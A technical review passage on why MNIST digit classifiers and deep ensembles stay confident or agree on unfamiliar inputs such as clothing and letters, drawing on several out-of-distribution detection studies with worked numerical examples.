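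| Greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.492 | 0.996 | 0.3% | 0.101 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Blurred noise | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.031 | 100.0% | 0.162 | 0.992 | 4.2% |
| Digits altered to cause errors | 0.999 | 0.358 | 99.2% | 0.854 | 0.692 | 78.2% |

ACET cut the mean confidence on clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, and the share of garments accepted as familiar from 12.1% to 0.3%. The error rate on test digits rose only slightly, from 0.51% to 0.66%. A simpler version that trains on noise without the search lowered the clothing figures to 0.373 and 2.7%, with a digit error rate of 0.74%. Both measures improved much less on letters under either method, and for some letters they can't improve, because a handwritten "o" may look exactly like a 0.

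The theorem still holds for the ACET network, but the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on random noise rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15. None of the scaled images had a confidence above 95% once their pixel values were back in the valid range.

The plain network was far less overconfident than Dupont's. Its mean confidence on clothing was 65.4%, while Dupont's was at least about 85%. With a mean of 65.4%, at most 62% of garments could have exceeded 99% confidence, even if the network gave all the others the minimum of 10%. Hein and colleagues trained every network with weight decay, a common form of regularisation, and note that this alone reduces overconfidence. The architectures and training schedules may also have differed, so weight decay may not account for the whole gap. But digit classifiers clearly differ in how confident they are about clothing.

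The table also gives an AUROC for clothing alone, 0.972 for a plain LeNet. This is close to the rough estimate of 0.98 made earlier from OpenOOD's combined figure for letters and clothing.

### Brightness or shared features

Since distance along a ray isn't enough to explain the confidence, something about clothing images in particular must produce large logits in a digit classifier. One candidate is brightness, because hidden units add up weighted pixel values and the average FashionMNIST pixel is more than twice as bright as the average MNIST pixel. Brighter pixels could make these sums larger, but not necessarily, because they can also fall on negative weights.

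Another possible explanation is that clothing shares some features with digits. A digit classifier is trained only to tell digits apart, so it learns features that help with that, perhaps vertical strokes or closed loops, and has no incentive to learn features that separate digits from clothing. If a trouser leg activates the vertical-stroke feature, the logit for 1 may rise, and the network may have no feature that detects fabric and lowers it.

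Hein and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on shared features better than one based on brightness. Letters, like digits, are pen strokes on a blank background, and they are about as dark. The plain network was more confident about them (0.821) than about any other unaltered images except the digits. Photographs rarely have a black background and are generally brighter than the clothing images, but mean confidence on them was 0.492. If brightness were the main cause, confidence should be higher on the photographs than on the letters.

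Pearce and colleagues tested more directly which images make a digit classifier confident. They shrank MNIST images to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and trained a convolutional network on them. They then generated 2^27 (over 100 million) random patterns and looked at the five most confident for each digit. These were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits, which supports the idea that a network responds to digit-like features wherever they occur. However, the resemblance is a judgement by eye, and the sample was a minute fraction of the 2^81 possible patterns.

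An image can share features with digits without looking like a digit to a person. Hein and colleagues examined the photographs on which their plain network was most confident, and found confidences of up to 99.6% on images that looked nothing like digits to them. A feature that separates digits well may not correspond to anything a person would name.

Neither explanation has strong evidence for clothing. One could test the brightness explanation directly by darkening the clothing images until their average pixel value matches that of the digits, then measuring confidence again. Hein and colleagues scaled only noise, so their experiment shows that brightness can raise confidence, but its role in clothing remains a conjecture. The evidence for shared features is better but indirect, since it comes from random patterns and comparisons between datasets, and it doesn't show which features a given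 coat triggers.

### Evidence that networks become more cautious

Networks usually become less confident as images get stranger, according to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that predictions drift towards a constant, which is the best single prediction a network could make without using the input. For a digit classifier, this constant gives each digit a probability equal to its share of the training set, or roughly 10%.

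Experiments tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three training objectives and both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by how easily a separate, simple classifier could learn to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily it could, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

According to Kang and colleagues, the weights in a network's later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, and training images produce features along them. The features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. The researchers checked these steps separately on MNIST and on colour photographs. As rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers weakened and less of it lay in the directions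 the weights respond to. When they replaced the features near the end of the network with zeros, the biases alone gave an output close to the constant.

For MNIST, however, the unfamiliar images were rotated digits, which have about as much ink as upright ones, so the test can't show what happens with brighter images or clothing. The graph of MNIST predictions also shows an average over many images of a 6. If the network confidently gives those images different labels, the average can still look uncertain. This problem doesn't affect the measurements of the internal signal or the results on the eight main datasets, where Kang and colleagues computed each input's distance from the constant before averaging.

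They also report exceptions. Digits altered to fool an MNIST classifier produced larger internal features than ordinary digits, and predictions farther from the constant. The same happened when they tested an age-estimating network on photographs of faces with specks of noise added. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased.

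In Hein and colleagues' table, the plain network's mean confidence similarly falls from 0.991 on digits to 0.654 on clothing, 0.492 on photographs and 0.463 on blurred noise. Even the lowest of these is more than four times 0.10, the confidence of a network that assigns equal probability to all ten digits.

Softmax confidence works as a detector of unfamiliar images only because of this partial fall in confidence. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that such detectors register the absence of familiar features rather than anything new in the image. In one test, a network was trained on six classes of small colour photographs. Images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from four new classes strongly activated about six. With fewer features contributing, the largest logit tends to fall.

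Another test used a network trained on photographs of eight kinds of object. Blurring the object in each picture identified the features that depended on it. The network was then tested on new kinds of object, and nearly all the variation in how novel these appeared came from the weakening of object features that supported a known class. Blurring a familiar object had a similar effect, and AUROC for separating known from new objects fell from 0.67 to 0.54, so a detector of this kind mistakes a hidden familiar object for a new one.

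The hypothesis also predicts that the largest logit should detect new classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, because each logit uses only the features relevant to its class. Dietterich and Guyer confirmed this on photographs. In their six-class test, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.88 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.60. In OpenOOD's results for digit classifiers, the prediction holds for held-out digits but fails for letters and clothing. So a digit classifier's features may contain evidence that a garment is unusual even when the largest logit doesn't.

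### When each pattern appears

Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the drift towards a constant. It concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' own theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. In either case, confidence depends on the features that reach the last layer. Pearce and colleagues summarise this dependence in a simplified formula for K classes:

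confidence = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−s × (1/(K − 1) + c))]

Here s is the overall strength of the last layer's features, and c measures how well their pattern matches that of the closest class, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula assumes that the classes are evenly spaced in the last layer and that the features match all the other classes equally badly.

Pearce and colleagues trained LeNets on three of the ten digits and tested them on clothing images from FashionMNIST. They let some networks learn their last-layer weights and froze those weights in various arrangements in the others. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with learned or evenly spaced weights were good at detecting that the clothing was unlike their training data.

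In an illustrative example with ten classes, a digit with feature strength s = 10 and match c = 1 gets a confidence of 0.9999. An image with the same strength but half the match (c = 0.5) still gets 0.98, and one with half the strength and a full match gets 0.97. Halving both lowers confidence to 0.70. A garment could therefore match a digit's pattern rather badly and still pass a threshold of 0.95.

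Scaling up an image eventually raises s without limit, which produces the near-certainty in the theorem. Rotating a digit or adding noise usually lowers both s and c, so predictions move towards the constant. Deliberate alterations can raise confidence again by strengthening the features, as Kang and colleagues found with altered digits. An image that resembles a trained class can also keep both s and c high, which Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls the "familiarity trap". This resemblance would explain the high confidence on letters here and on sneakers in the earlier experiment with networks trained on clothing.

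For a digit classifier, clothing falls somewhere between these cases. Pearce and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet18, on all ten digits and tested it on FashionMNIST and three sets of colour images. Unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker and less typical features, both in this network and in others trained on different datasets. This is further evidence against brightness as the main cause. Softmax entropy separated digits from the unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.963. When they instead estimated how common each image's last-layer features were among the training digits, the AUROC rose to 0.995.

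They attribute the difference of 3.2 points mainly to the softmax, which can be confident about feature patterns that no digit produces, and the remaining 0.5 points to unfamiliar images whose features coincide with those of digits. On average across networks trained on five different datasets, coinciding features were a larger problem than the softmax (7.4 points against 4.2), but for digits the softmax was the larger problem. Clothing may trigger some of the same features as digits, but seldom in the same combination, and the softmax discards much of that difference.

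## Why separately trained networks can give the same wrong answer

If one member of an ensemble classifies a coat as an 8 with near certainty, averaging the members' predictions can still expose the mistake, provided that other members predict different digits with near certainty. Each member's answer depends partly on things that all the members share, such as the training images, and partly on its own random starting weights and the order of its training images. The larger the shared part, the more often the members make the same mistake.

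### A linear model of an ensemble

Consider only the digits 8 and 3, and define a member's margin as its logit for 8 minus its logit for 3. A positive margin is a vote for 8. If the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values x, then for member m it is

margin(m) = [w + e(m)]·x = S + E(m)

The vector w is the average of the weights of all the networks that the same training procedure could produce, and e(m) is the deviation of member m's weights from that average. Every member has the same shared part, S = w·x, and its own independent part, E(m) = e(m)·x. We assume that E(m) is normally distributed with mean zero, and call its standard deviation, σ, the member spread.

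The votes depend only on the ratio of the shared margin S to the member spread σ. Suppose a coat has S = 6 and σ = 1.5. A member votes for 3 only if its own deviation is below −6, which is four standard deviations below the mean and happens about 3 times in 100,000, so five members almost always agree on 8. If S is only 0.75, half of σ, a member votes for 3 about 31% of the time, and all five agree about 16% of the time.

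| Shared margin divided by member spread | A member changes sides | Five members agree | Ten members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 89% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Adding members to the ensemble helps a lot when the ratio is low but very little when it is high. At a ratio of 2, going from five members to ten only reduces unanimous votes from 89% to 79%.

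Multiplying every pixel value by α multiplies both the shared margin S and each member's deviation E(m) by α. Their ratio stays the same, so no member changes its vote, but confidence does change. With a shared margin of 1 and a spread of 0.25, a typical member gives the 8 a probability of 0.73. Multiplying the pixel values by six raises the shared margin to 6, the spread to 1.5 and the typical probability to 0.998.

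Scaling an image up, which moves it further from the origin, can amplify an existing split between the ensemble's members but can't create one. If all five members already vote for the same class, scaling eventually pushes their probabilities for that class towards 1 and the disagreement score towards zero. If they are split four to one, the score rises towards 0.50, the entropy of a four-to-one split.

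This carries over to ReLU networks far out along a ray. Hein and colleagues proved that each network there reduces to a single affine function whose constant term becomes negligible. Closer in, the ensemble members cross the boundaries between their linear regions at different points, and their votes can change along the ray.

Direction matters more than distance. If the 784 entries of e(m) vary independently with standard deviation τ, the member spread is τ times the length of x. The shared margin is the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle θ between them. The length of x cancels:

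S / σ = (length of w / τ) × cos θ

Suppose the length of w is 20 times τ. An image at 78 degrees to the shared weights, where the cosine is 0.2, has a ratio of 4, and the members vote almost unanimously. At 88.6 degrees the ratio is 0.5 and the members usually split. So the members can agree on an image that is nearly at right angles to their shared weights.

### How often members would agree by chance

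An experimenter who counts unanimous errors needs a baseline for comparison. If five members each pick one of ten digits at random, they all agree on one image in 10,000 on average, since 10 × (1/10)^5 = 0.0001. But if each member independently labels half of all clothing images as 8, all five choose 8 for about 3% of the images (0.5^5 = 0.031). If each labels 70% of them as 8, all five choose 8 for about 17%.

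These higher baselines apply only when the members favour the same digit. If each of the five members assigns half of the clothing images to a different favourite digit and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, five independent votes all match on only about one image in 38,000.

Agreement above the baseline shows that members respond alike to the same image. For an image x, let q(k|x) be the probability that a newly trained network labels it k. Once the image is fixed, separately trained members are independent draws, so five of them agree with probability

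q(0|x)^5 + q(1|x)^5 + … + q(9|x)^5

The expected rate of unanimity is the average of this sum over the clothing images. The baseline instead averages q(k|x) over the images first and then takes the fifth power. An average of fifth powers is never smaller than the fifth power of the average, and the two are equal only if every image has the same label probabilities. If every network labels the same half of the images 8 and the other half 3, unanimity is 100% while the baseline is 6%.

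The ensembles that Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues trained on clothing show why label counts are needed. Their five plain members agreed on at least 10.4% of MNIST digits. Independent votes could produce that rate if each member gave the same clothing label to about 64% of all digits. To match the 30.1% for photographs, each would have to give one label to about 79% of them. Both rates are possible. For sneakers, each member would have to give one label to about 95% of the images, which is quite plausible for a single kind of shoe. Within such a uniform group, almost all the agreement could come from the members sharing the same most frequent label.

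### Where the shared part comes from

The members of a standard deep ensemble all train on the same images. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measured how much this matters on an artificial task. Each input has a number from 0 to 7 and 16 random bits. The correct label depends only on whether the number is at least 4, but the given label is wrong 10% or 20% of the time, so even the best classifier has an error rate of 15%.

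Nikolaou trained copies of several kinds of classifier on 4,096 examples, either giving each copy a fresh sample or giving all of them the same sample and changing only the random seed.

| Classifier | Copies disagree, fresh samples | Copies disagree, same sample | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 30.6% | 10.3% | 28.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 29.5% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 17.0% | 8.0% | 21.3% |
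| Random forest | 1.4% | 0.6% | 15.4% |

When copies of a classifier were trained on the same data, more than half of their disagreement disappeared, and this held for every classifier. Nearest-neighbour copies trained on the same sample never disagree, because the method has no random element and gives each input the label of the closest training example. Yet each copy is wrong on more than a quarter of new inputs.

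Nikolaou expresses the same point as an identity. Over everything that could vary in training, the entropy of a classifier's label for an input equals the information the label carries about the training sample plus the information it carries about the seed once the sample is fixed. An ensemble whose members are all trained on the same data can reveal only the seed part.

Partial overlap between training sets also produces agreement. In five-fold cross-validation, each example is used to train four of the five models, so one mislabelled example can cause the same mistake in all four. In MNIST, an oddly written 8 could have a similar effect if every member of the ensemble learns from it.

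The percentages in the table don't transfer to clothing images, because none of the classifiers is a neural network and the inputs come from the same source as the training data. Even given this result, separate training data isn't an easy fix, since resampling the data for each member made Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ensembles worse.

Architecture also affects how much the members share. Some pixels at the edge of the MNIST grid are blank in every training digit. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If blank pixels have the value 0, training therefore leaves their weights at their random starting values, which differ between members. When a sleeve or trouser leg reaches the edge, its pixel values are multiplied by those weights, which adds to the independent part of the margin.

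Two common design choices reduce this source of variety. Weight decay shrinks the unused weights towards zero in every member. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so edge pixels pass through filters that training has adapted to pen strokes in the middle of the image. We can infer both effects from how the networks compute their outputs, but not how many garments would receive unanimous votes as a result.

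Members may also rely on the same features because training tends to find simple ones first. Suppose either the amount of ink or the number of closed loops is enough to tell 8s from 1s. If training leads every member to use the amount of ink, whatever its starting weights, they will all give a bright coat a high logit for 8. If half of them used loops, the members might disagree about the coat.

The task limits what a network has to learn. For example, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small LeNet to distinguish cars from trucks and tested it on dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks. The task doesn't require any network trained on it to learn features that separate cars or trucks from dogs. The experiment used only one network, so it doesn't show that others would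 also label the dogs as trucks.

### Networks that extrapolate in the same direction

Shared data can also make ensemble members agree far outside the range of that data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe a ReLU network trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. The network learns a slope of about 6 near the right-hand edge. With no data beyond the edge to change that slope, it continues in a straight line and predicts roughly 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

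Another network with different starting weights has to fit the same data near the edge, so it will end up with a similar slope. If the members' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, their predictions at x = 6, which is 3 units past the edge, have a standard deviation of 0.9. That would be only a tenth of the members' shared error of 9.

Rocha and colleagues measured a ratio close to this in a test with two inputs. They tested an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks on the target 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin, at distances outside the training range. Disagreement here is the spread of numerical predictions, since there are no class probabilities. The ensemble's error was 2.42, and its disagreement was 0.09 times the error. They attribute the consensus to the members all extrapolating "affinely in the same direction".

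The networks in a second ensemble all received r directly, so their predictions could not depend on the angle. This shared architecture made them accurate at unseen angles, where their error was 0.046 and their disagreement was 1.85 times the error. At unseen distances, their error was 4.88, worse than that of the ordinary networks, and their disagreement was again not a reliable sign of error.

In a third test, six networks learned sin(x² + y²) on part of a ring and then made predictions farther out. Their errors were above 4, although the true values stay between −1 and 1, and their disagreement was about a quarter of the error. They also disagreed more at points where the formula repeats values from the training region than at points where it doesn't. Someone who knew the formula could work out the repeated values, so disagreement didn't indicate which answers the data could determine.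 That is a demanding test for networks that cannot represent a sine wave exactly.

These tests use regression with two inputs, where training data constrain the slope in most directions. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and digits leave many directions unconstrained, so ensemble members can differ more. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim about growing errors to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They accept Kang and colleagues' evidence that the outputs of other networks drift towards a constant. That drift would also make the members agree, but their probabilities would be nearly uniform, which predictive entropy would detect.

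### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li and colleagues make a more general objection to using disagreement as a detector. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels applies. They argue that estimating this uncertainty better won't determine whether the image comes from the training source, which is a separate question.

They consider what would happen with unlimited training data. Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about a model's weights as a probability distribution, called the posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. With unlimited images of digits, it would narrow to a single setting of the weights, and disagreement would be zero for every image, including images of coats. Yet coats would still be unlike anything in the training data, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can't be used to determine whether an image is unfamiliar.

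To illustrate this, they trained one linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks from the internal features of a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network trained on ImageNet. They estimated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

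It is less clear that the argument applies to five networks trained on 60,000 digits. For disagreement about coats to vanish, the digits must eventually determine how the network responds to coats. Whether they do depends on the model. In a linear model with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, n training examples leave the weight in a given direction with a posterior variance of

1 / (1 + n s²)

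where s² is the average squared size of the training inputs in that direction. If s² is 1, the remaining spread falls from 0.10 with 100 examples to 0.01 with 10,000. If s² is 0.0001, the spread is still 0.71 with 10,000 examples. And if the inputs are always zero in that direction, as at a blank corner pixel, the spread stays at 1 no matter how many digits the model sees.

The conditions in Li and colleagues' experiment favour their argument, because only a linear layer was uncertain and photographs probably vary at least a little in most of that layer's input features. Every model in the posterior used the same fixed features. In an ensemble of full digit classifiers, the features also differ between members, and two networks can give identical outputs on all digits but different outputs on coats.

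A deep ensemble isn't a sample from an exact posterior. Li and colleagues describe it as a relatively accurate approximation, but its members differ because of random starts and shuffling, and no theorem guarantees that their spread shrinks at the same rate as the posterior's. Training five-member ensembles on increasing numbers of digits and measuring their disagreement on clothing would test this. The result can't be inferred from Li and colleagues' Laplace experiment. In the OpenOOD benchmark, ensembles trained on digits still ranked unfamiliar letters and clothing better than a single network did, so any collapse in disagreement with more data is far from complete at the size of MNIST.

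The two questions remain distinct even with limited data. Suppose a scrawled digit has a shared margin of 0.3 and a member spread of 0.6, while a coat has a shared margin of 6 and a spread of 1.5. The members' logits vary 2.5 times as much on the coat, but the ratio of margin to spread is 0.5 for the digit and 4 for the coat, so the members often disagree about the digit and agree on the coat. A detector based on their votes or probabilities would wrongly rate the coat as more familiar than the digit.

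### Averaging and infinitely wide networks

Averaging the margins of M networks reduces the spread of the independent part from σ to σ/√M and leaves the shared part unchanged. When the shared margin is half of σ, five single networks all agree 16% of the time. With five ensembles of 16 networks each, the ratio of shared margin to spread rises from 0.5 to 2, and the ensembles all agree 89% of the time.

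Kirsch calls this effect epistemic uncertainty collapse. As each ensemble grows, its average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce, so separate ensembles approach the same prediction. The individual networks still differ. Their total disagreement equals the disagreement between ensembles plus the average disagreement within each ensemble, and as the ensembles grow, more of it is within them and less is between them.

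Kirsch suggests that wide networks may average over many internal units in a similar way, which would make them agree more. In support, he cites neural tangent kernel theory, which describes networks of unlimited width. By his account, all random starts lead to the same function in that limit, so the members of an ensemble no longer disagree. He calls the link between the theory and his hypothesis speculative.

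The claim that all starts reach the same function needs a qualification. In the theory's standard setting, the kernel k(x, x′) measures how much a training step on image x′ moves the output for image x, and in the limit it is the same for every random start. The output before training, f₀(x), still depends on the random start. With one training image x₁, a target y and training to zero squared error, the final output is

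f(x) = r·y + [f₀(x) − r·f₀(x₁)], where r = k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁)

This again has a shared part, r·y, and an independent part, which is in brackets. On the training image, r is 1 and the independent part is zero, so all members output y. On other images, the independent part is usually not zero.

For example, let y be 1 and let r be 0.5 for a coat. Before training, network A outputs 0.3 on the digit and 0.8 on the coat, while network B outputs −0.1 and −0.4. After training, both output 1 on the digit. On the coat, A outputs 0.5 + 0.65 = 1.15 and B outputs 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so their outputs differ by 1 even though both networks are infinitely wide. With many training images, r becomes a list of weights, one for each image, but the members' outputs still differ because their initial functions differ.

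Kirsch's statement is correct if the initial outputs are zero, which an experimenter can arrange by subtracting them or by making the starting weights of the last layer very small. Both networks then output 0.5 on the coat. With the usual random starts, infinite width gives all members the same kernel, but some disagreement remains. The formula also assumes squared error. Digit classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margins on digits grow, so longer training can enlarge the shared part while the differences left over from the random start stay about the same size.

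### Comparing members with their consensus

Another way to look for errors is to compare each model with the majority. Nikolaou analyses this method for choosing among models without trustworthy labels. For each model, take the label it would give most often if someone retrained it many times, and call this its typical label. The consensus is the most common typical label among all the models. Let D be the share of inputs on which a model's typical label differs from the consensus, β the share on which it differs from the best possible label, and δ the share on which the consensus itself differs from the best label. Then

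|D − β| ≤ δ

This holds because a model that differs from the best label must either differ from the consensus or make the same mistake as the consensus. If the consensus is wrong on 2% of inputs and a model differs from it on 10%, the model differs from the best label on between 8% and 12% of inputs. But a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the consensus has D = 0, however large β is.

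Every digit label is wrong for a clothing image, so one can set both β and δ to 1, and the inequality then allows any value of D. Comparing members with their majority could reveal a member that labels coats differently from the rest, but it could not show whether the majority was right to label them at all.

Nikolaou's example of a shared error comes from biased labels. Suppose 30% of the training examples in class 0 are mislabelled as 1, and no examples in class 1 are mislabelled. An input with a 40% chance of being class 1 then has a 58% chance of being labelled 1 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3). Every model that learns these labels accurately will answer 1, although 0 is more likely to be correct. The models agree, their predictions remain stable after retraining, and a validation set with the same labelling bias makes the wrong answer look correct.

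Experiments on 15 real datasets fit this account. Nikolaou trained each of six kinds of model on two separate halves of the data and picked the kind whose two versions agreed most. When labelling errors were equally common from any class to any other, the chosen model's error rate averaged 0.22 percentage points higher than the best model's. When some classes were mislabelled more often than others, the gap was 1.21 points. Using the consensus of a larger pool of 19 model configurations reduced that gap to 0.57 points.

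The larger pool included linear models, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. Nikolaou warns that the consensus becomes unreliable when many of the models are nearly identical and share a bias, and recommends giving each group of such models a single vote. By that standard, five networks with the same architecture and training digits might together deserve little more than one vote.

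## Experiments that vary the width, number and variety of members

### Wider members disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers. They varied the number of units in those layers and the number of MNIST digits in the training set, then measured the average disagreement on test digits. More training digits reduced disagreement, as expected. More units also reduced it for any given training set, although one might expect larger networks to disagree more because they can fit the same digits in more ways. The larger networks were also somewhat more accurate, so poor training can't explain their lower disagreement.

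They then compared the test digits with FashionMNIST clothing. Average disagreement was higher on clothing for every combination of network size and training set, but in the ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. Disagreement about clothing therefore hasn't fallen to zero at the scale of MNIST, though Li and colleagues expect it to with unlimited data.

Kirsch repeated the width experiment and published the numbers. His narrowest networks have 64 units in the first hidden layer and 32 in the second, with about 53,000 parameters in total. His widest have 128 times as many units in each hidden layer and about 40 million parameters. He trained ten members at each of seven widths, and the table shows five of those widths. The noisy digits come from a degraded version of MNIST, on which the ensembles were right only 76% to 78% of the time.

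| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on noisy digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC of disagreement, digits against clothing | AUROC of predictive entropy, digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
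| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, disagreement fell by half on clothing and by about three quarters on digits, while accuracy on ordinary digits stayed between 98% and 98.7%. Nearly all of the fall came before ×32. From ×32 to ×128, the number of parameters grew more than tenfold, but disagreement on clothing stayed at 0.110. This is consistent with the earlier point that random starts can leave some disagreement even at infinite width, though the data don't rule out a further fall in still wider networks.

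The ten widest networks' average disagreement of 0.110 is low. If nine members are certain of an 8 and the tenth is certain of a 3, disagreement is about 0.33. For the average to be 0.110, at least two-thirds of the garments must have scored below that. This doesn't prove that the networks were all confident on those garments, since they may have been undecided in the same way.

The members disagreed nearly as much on the noisy digits as on the clothing at every width, so a user can't tell from a high disagreement score whether an image shows a garment or a hard-to-read digit.

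### A lower level with the same ranking

AUROC rose slightly even though disagreement collapsed, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The invented scores below, for four digits and four garments, have averages close to Kirsch's. Widening the networks divides the digit scores by four and the clothing scores by two.

| Members | Disagreement on four digits | Disagreement on four garments | AUROC | Garments above 0.14 |
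|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Wide | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.0225 | 0.025, 0.075, 0.125, 0.225 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the narrow ensemble, one digit scores higher than one garment, so 15 of the 16 digit-garment pairs are in the right order. In the wide ensemble, the digit scores fall more than the garment scores, and every garment ranks above every digit. But an alarm set at 0.14 now catches one garment instead of three. Resetting it to 0.024, just above the highest digit score, would catch all four.

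Anyone who switches to larger networks therefore has to reset the threshold using digits scored by those networks. Comparing the raw disagreement of two ensembles of different widths is also misleading, because the wider one appears to have learned more about clothing when it has not.

AUROC rises by only 0.024, and Kirsch gives no margin of error, so the result is better evidence that width does no harm here than that it helps. Predictive entropy also separated clothing from digits slightly better than disagreement did at every width. Both measures scored well below the 0.972 that Hein and colleagues' plain LeNet reached with softmax confidence alone. That single convolutional network outperformed ten fully connected ones, and making those 128 times wider barely narrowed the gap, although the two experiments also differ in training.

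The ranking can also fail with other data. Fellaji and Pennerath trained similar ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Ensembles of large networks trained on few photographs disagreed less about the house numbers than about new photographs of familiar classes, and AUROC fell below 0.5. The same happened with small networks trained on many photographs, for reasons they were still investigating. Large networks trained on many photographs detected the house numbers well.

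### Ensembles made of ensembles

Kirsch suspects that wide networks average internally. If so, comparing several of them is like comparing several ensembles. To see how disagreement between ensembles behaves, he split 24 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. He then averaged the outputs within each group and measured disagreement between the averages. As the groups grew, disagreement on SVHN house numbers fell sharply, and the AUROC for telling SVHN images from CIFAR-10 photographs slowly declined.

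Every grouping contains the same 24 networks, so their total disagreement can't change. By the chain rule for mutual information, any decrease in disagreement between groups is matched by an equal increase within them.

Suppose four members each classify an image of a house number with complete certainty. A and C classify it as a cat, and B and D as a ship, so the total disagreement is ln 2, or 0.69. If we group A with B and C with D, each group's average is split evenly between cat and ship. The two averages are identical, so all the disagreement is within the groups. If we instead group A with C and B with D, one group predicts cat and the other ship, so all the disagreement is between the groups. Large random groups usually resemble the first arrangement, because each gets a similar mix of members.

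The design somewhat exaggerates the collapse, because making the groups larger also leaves fewer of them. Two groups can disagree by at most 0.69, while 24 separate networks can reach the ten-class maximum of 2.30. When outputs differ only slightly, disagreement is roughly proportional to the variance between them. By that approximation, going from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve cuts disagreement about 23-fold. Averaging accounts for a factor of 12, and having so few groups accounts for a factor of nearly 2.

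Kirsch ran a simpler experiment that avoids this problem by always comparing ten groups. He fitted small networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and varied the group size from 1 to 64. Disagreement between groups still fell as the groups grew. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way as he added trees, so the effect comes from averaging and isn't specific to neural networks.

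The remedy is easy with 24 networks, since one can compare the individual members instead of the group averages. Doing the same with a wide network requires finding members inside it. Kirsch tried this with one digit classifier at ×64 width. He searched for ten sub-networks, each keeping only some rows and columns of every weight matrix, without retraining the weights. The search favoured sub-networks that still classified the training digits well but differed from one another as much as possible.

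The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. That fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, but the search for sub-networks favored ones that differed. A network with nearly 12 million parameters may contain many usable digit classifiers whether or not its output averages over them. Kirsch agrees that the result doesn't prove his explanation.

Splitting the network into sub-networks did not help to detect clothing either. The average gap in entropy between clothing and digits was larger for the sub-networks, but the original network ranked the images better. He also split large ImageNet classifiers into members by treating their predictions for different parts of a photograph as separate votes. The results were mixed, and he tested these classifiers only on photographs from familiar classes.

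### From one network to fifty

Adding members is the simplest way to strengthen an ensemble, but it can only average out errors that the members don't share. In *Towards Consistent Predictive Confidence through Fitted Ensembles*, Kardan, Sharma and Stanley (2021) trained 50 convolutional networks on MNIST. They chose 50 to ensure that adding more would bring no further improvement. The ensemble was still more than 95% confident about roughly 34% of the notMNIST letters.

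If the average confidence of 50 networks is above 0.95, at least 46 of them must predict the same digit. A network that predicts a different digit can give the leading digit a probability of at most 0.5, which lowers the average by at least 0.01, so no more than four networks can do this. About a third of the letters exceeded 0.95. Under the rule given earlier, guaranteeing a unanimous error would require an average of 0.99.

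The figure is for letters, some of which look like digits, and may differ for clothing. Kardan and colleagues also trained without weight decay, and Hein and colleagues found that weight decay reduces overconfidence. Because Kardan and colleagues compare the 50 networks only with their own method, readers can't tell how much each additional network helped.

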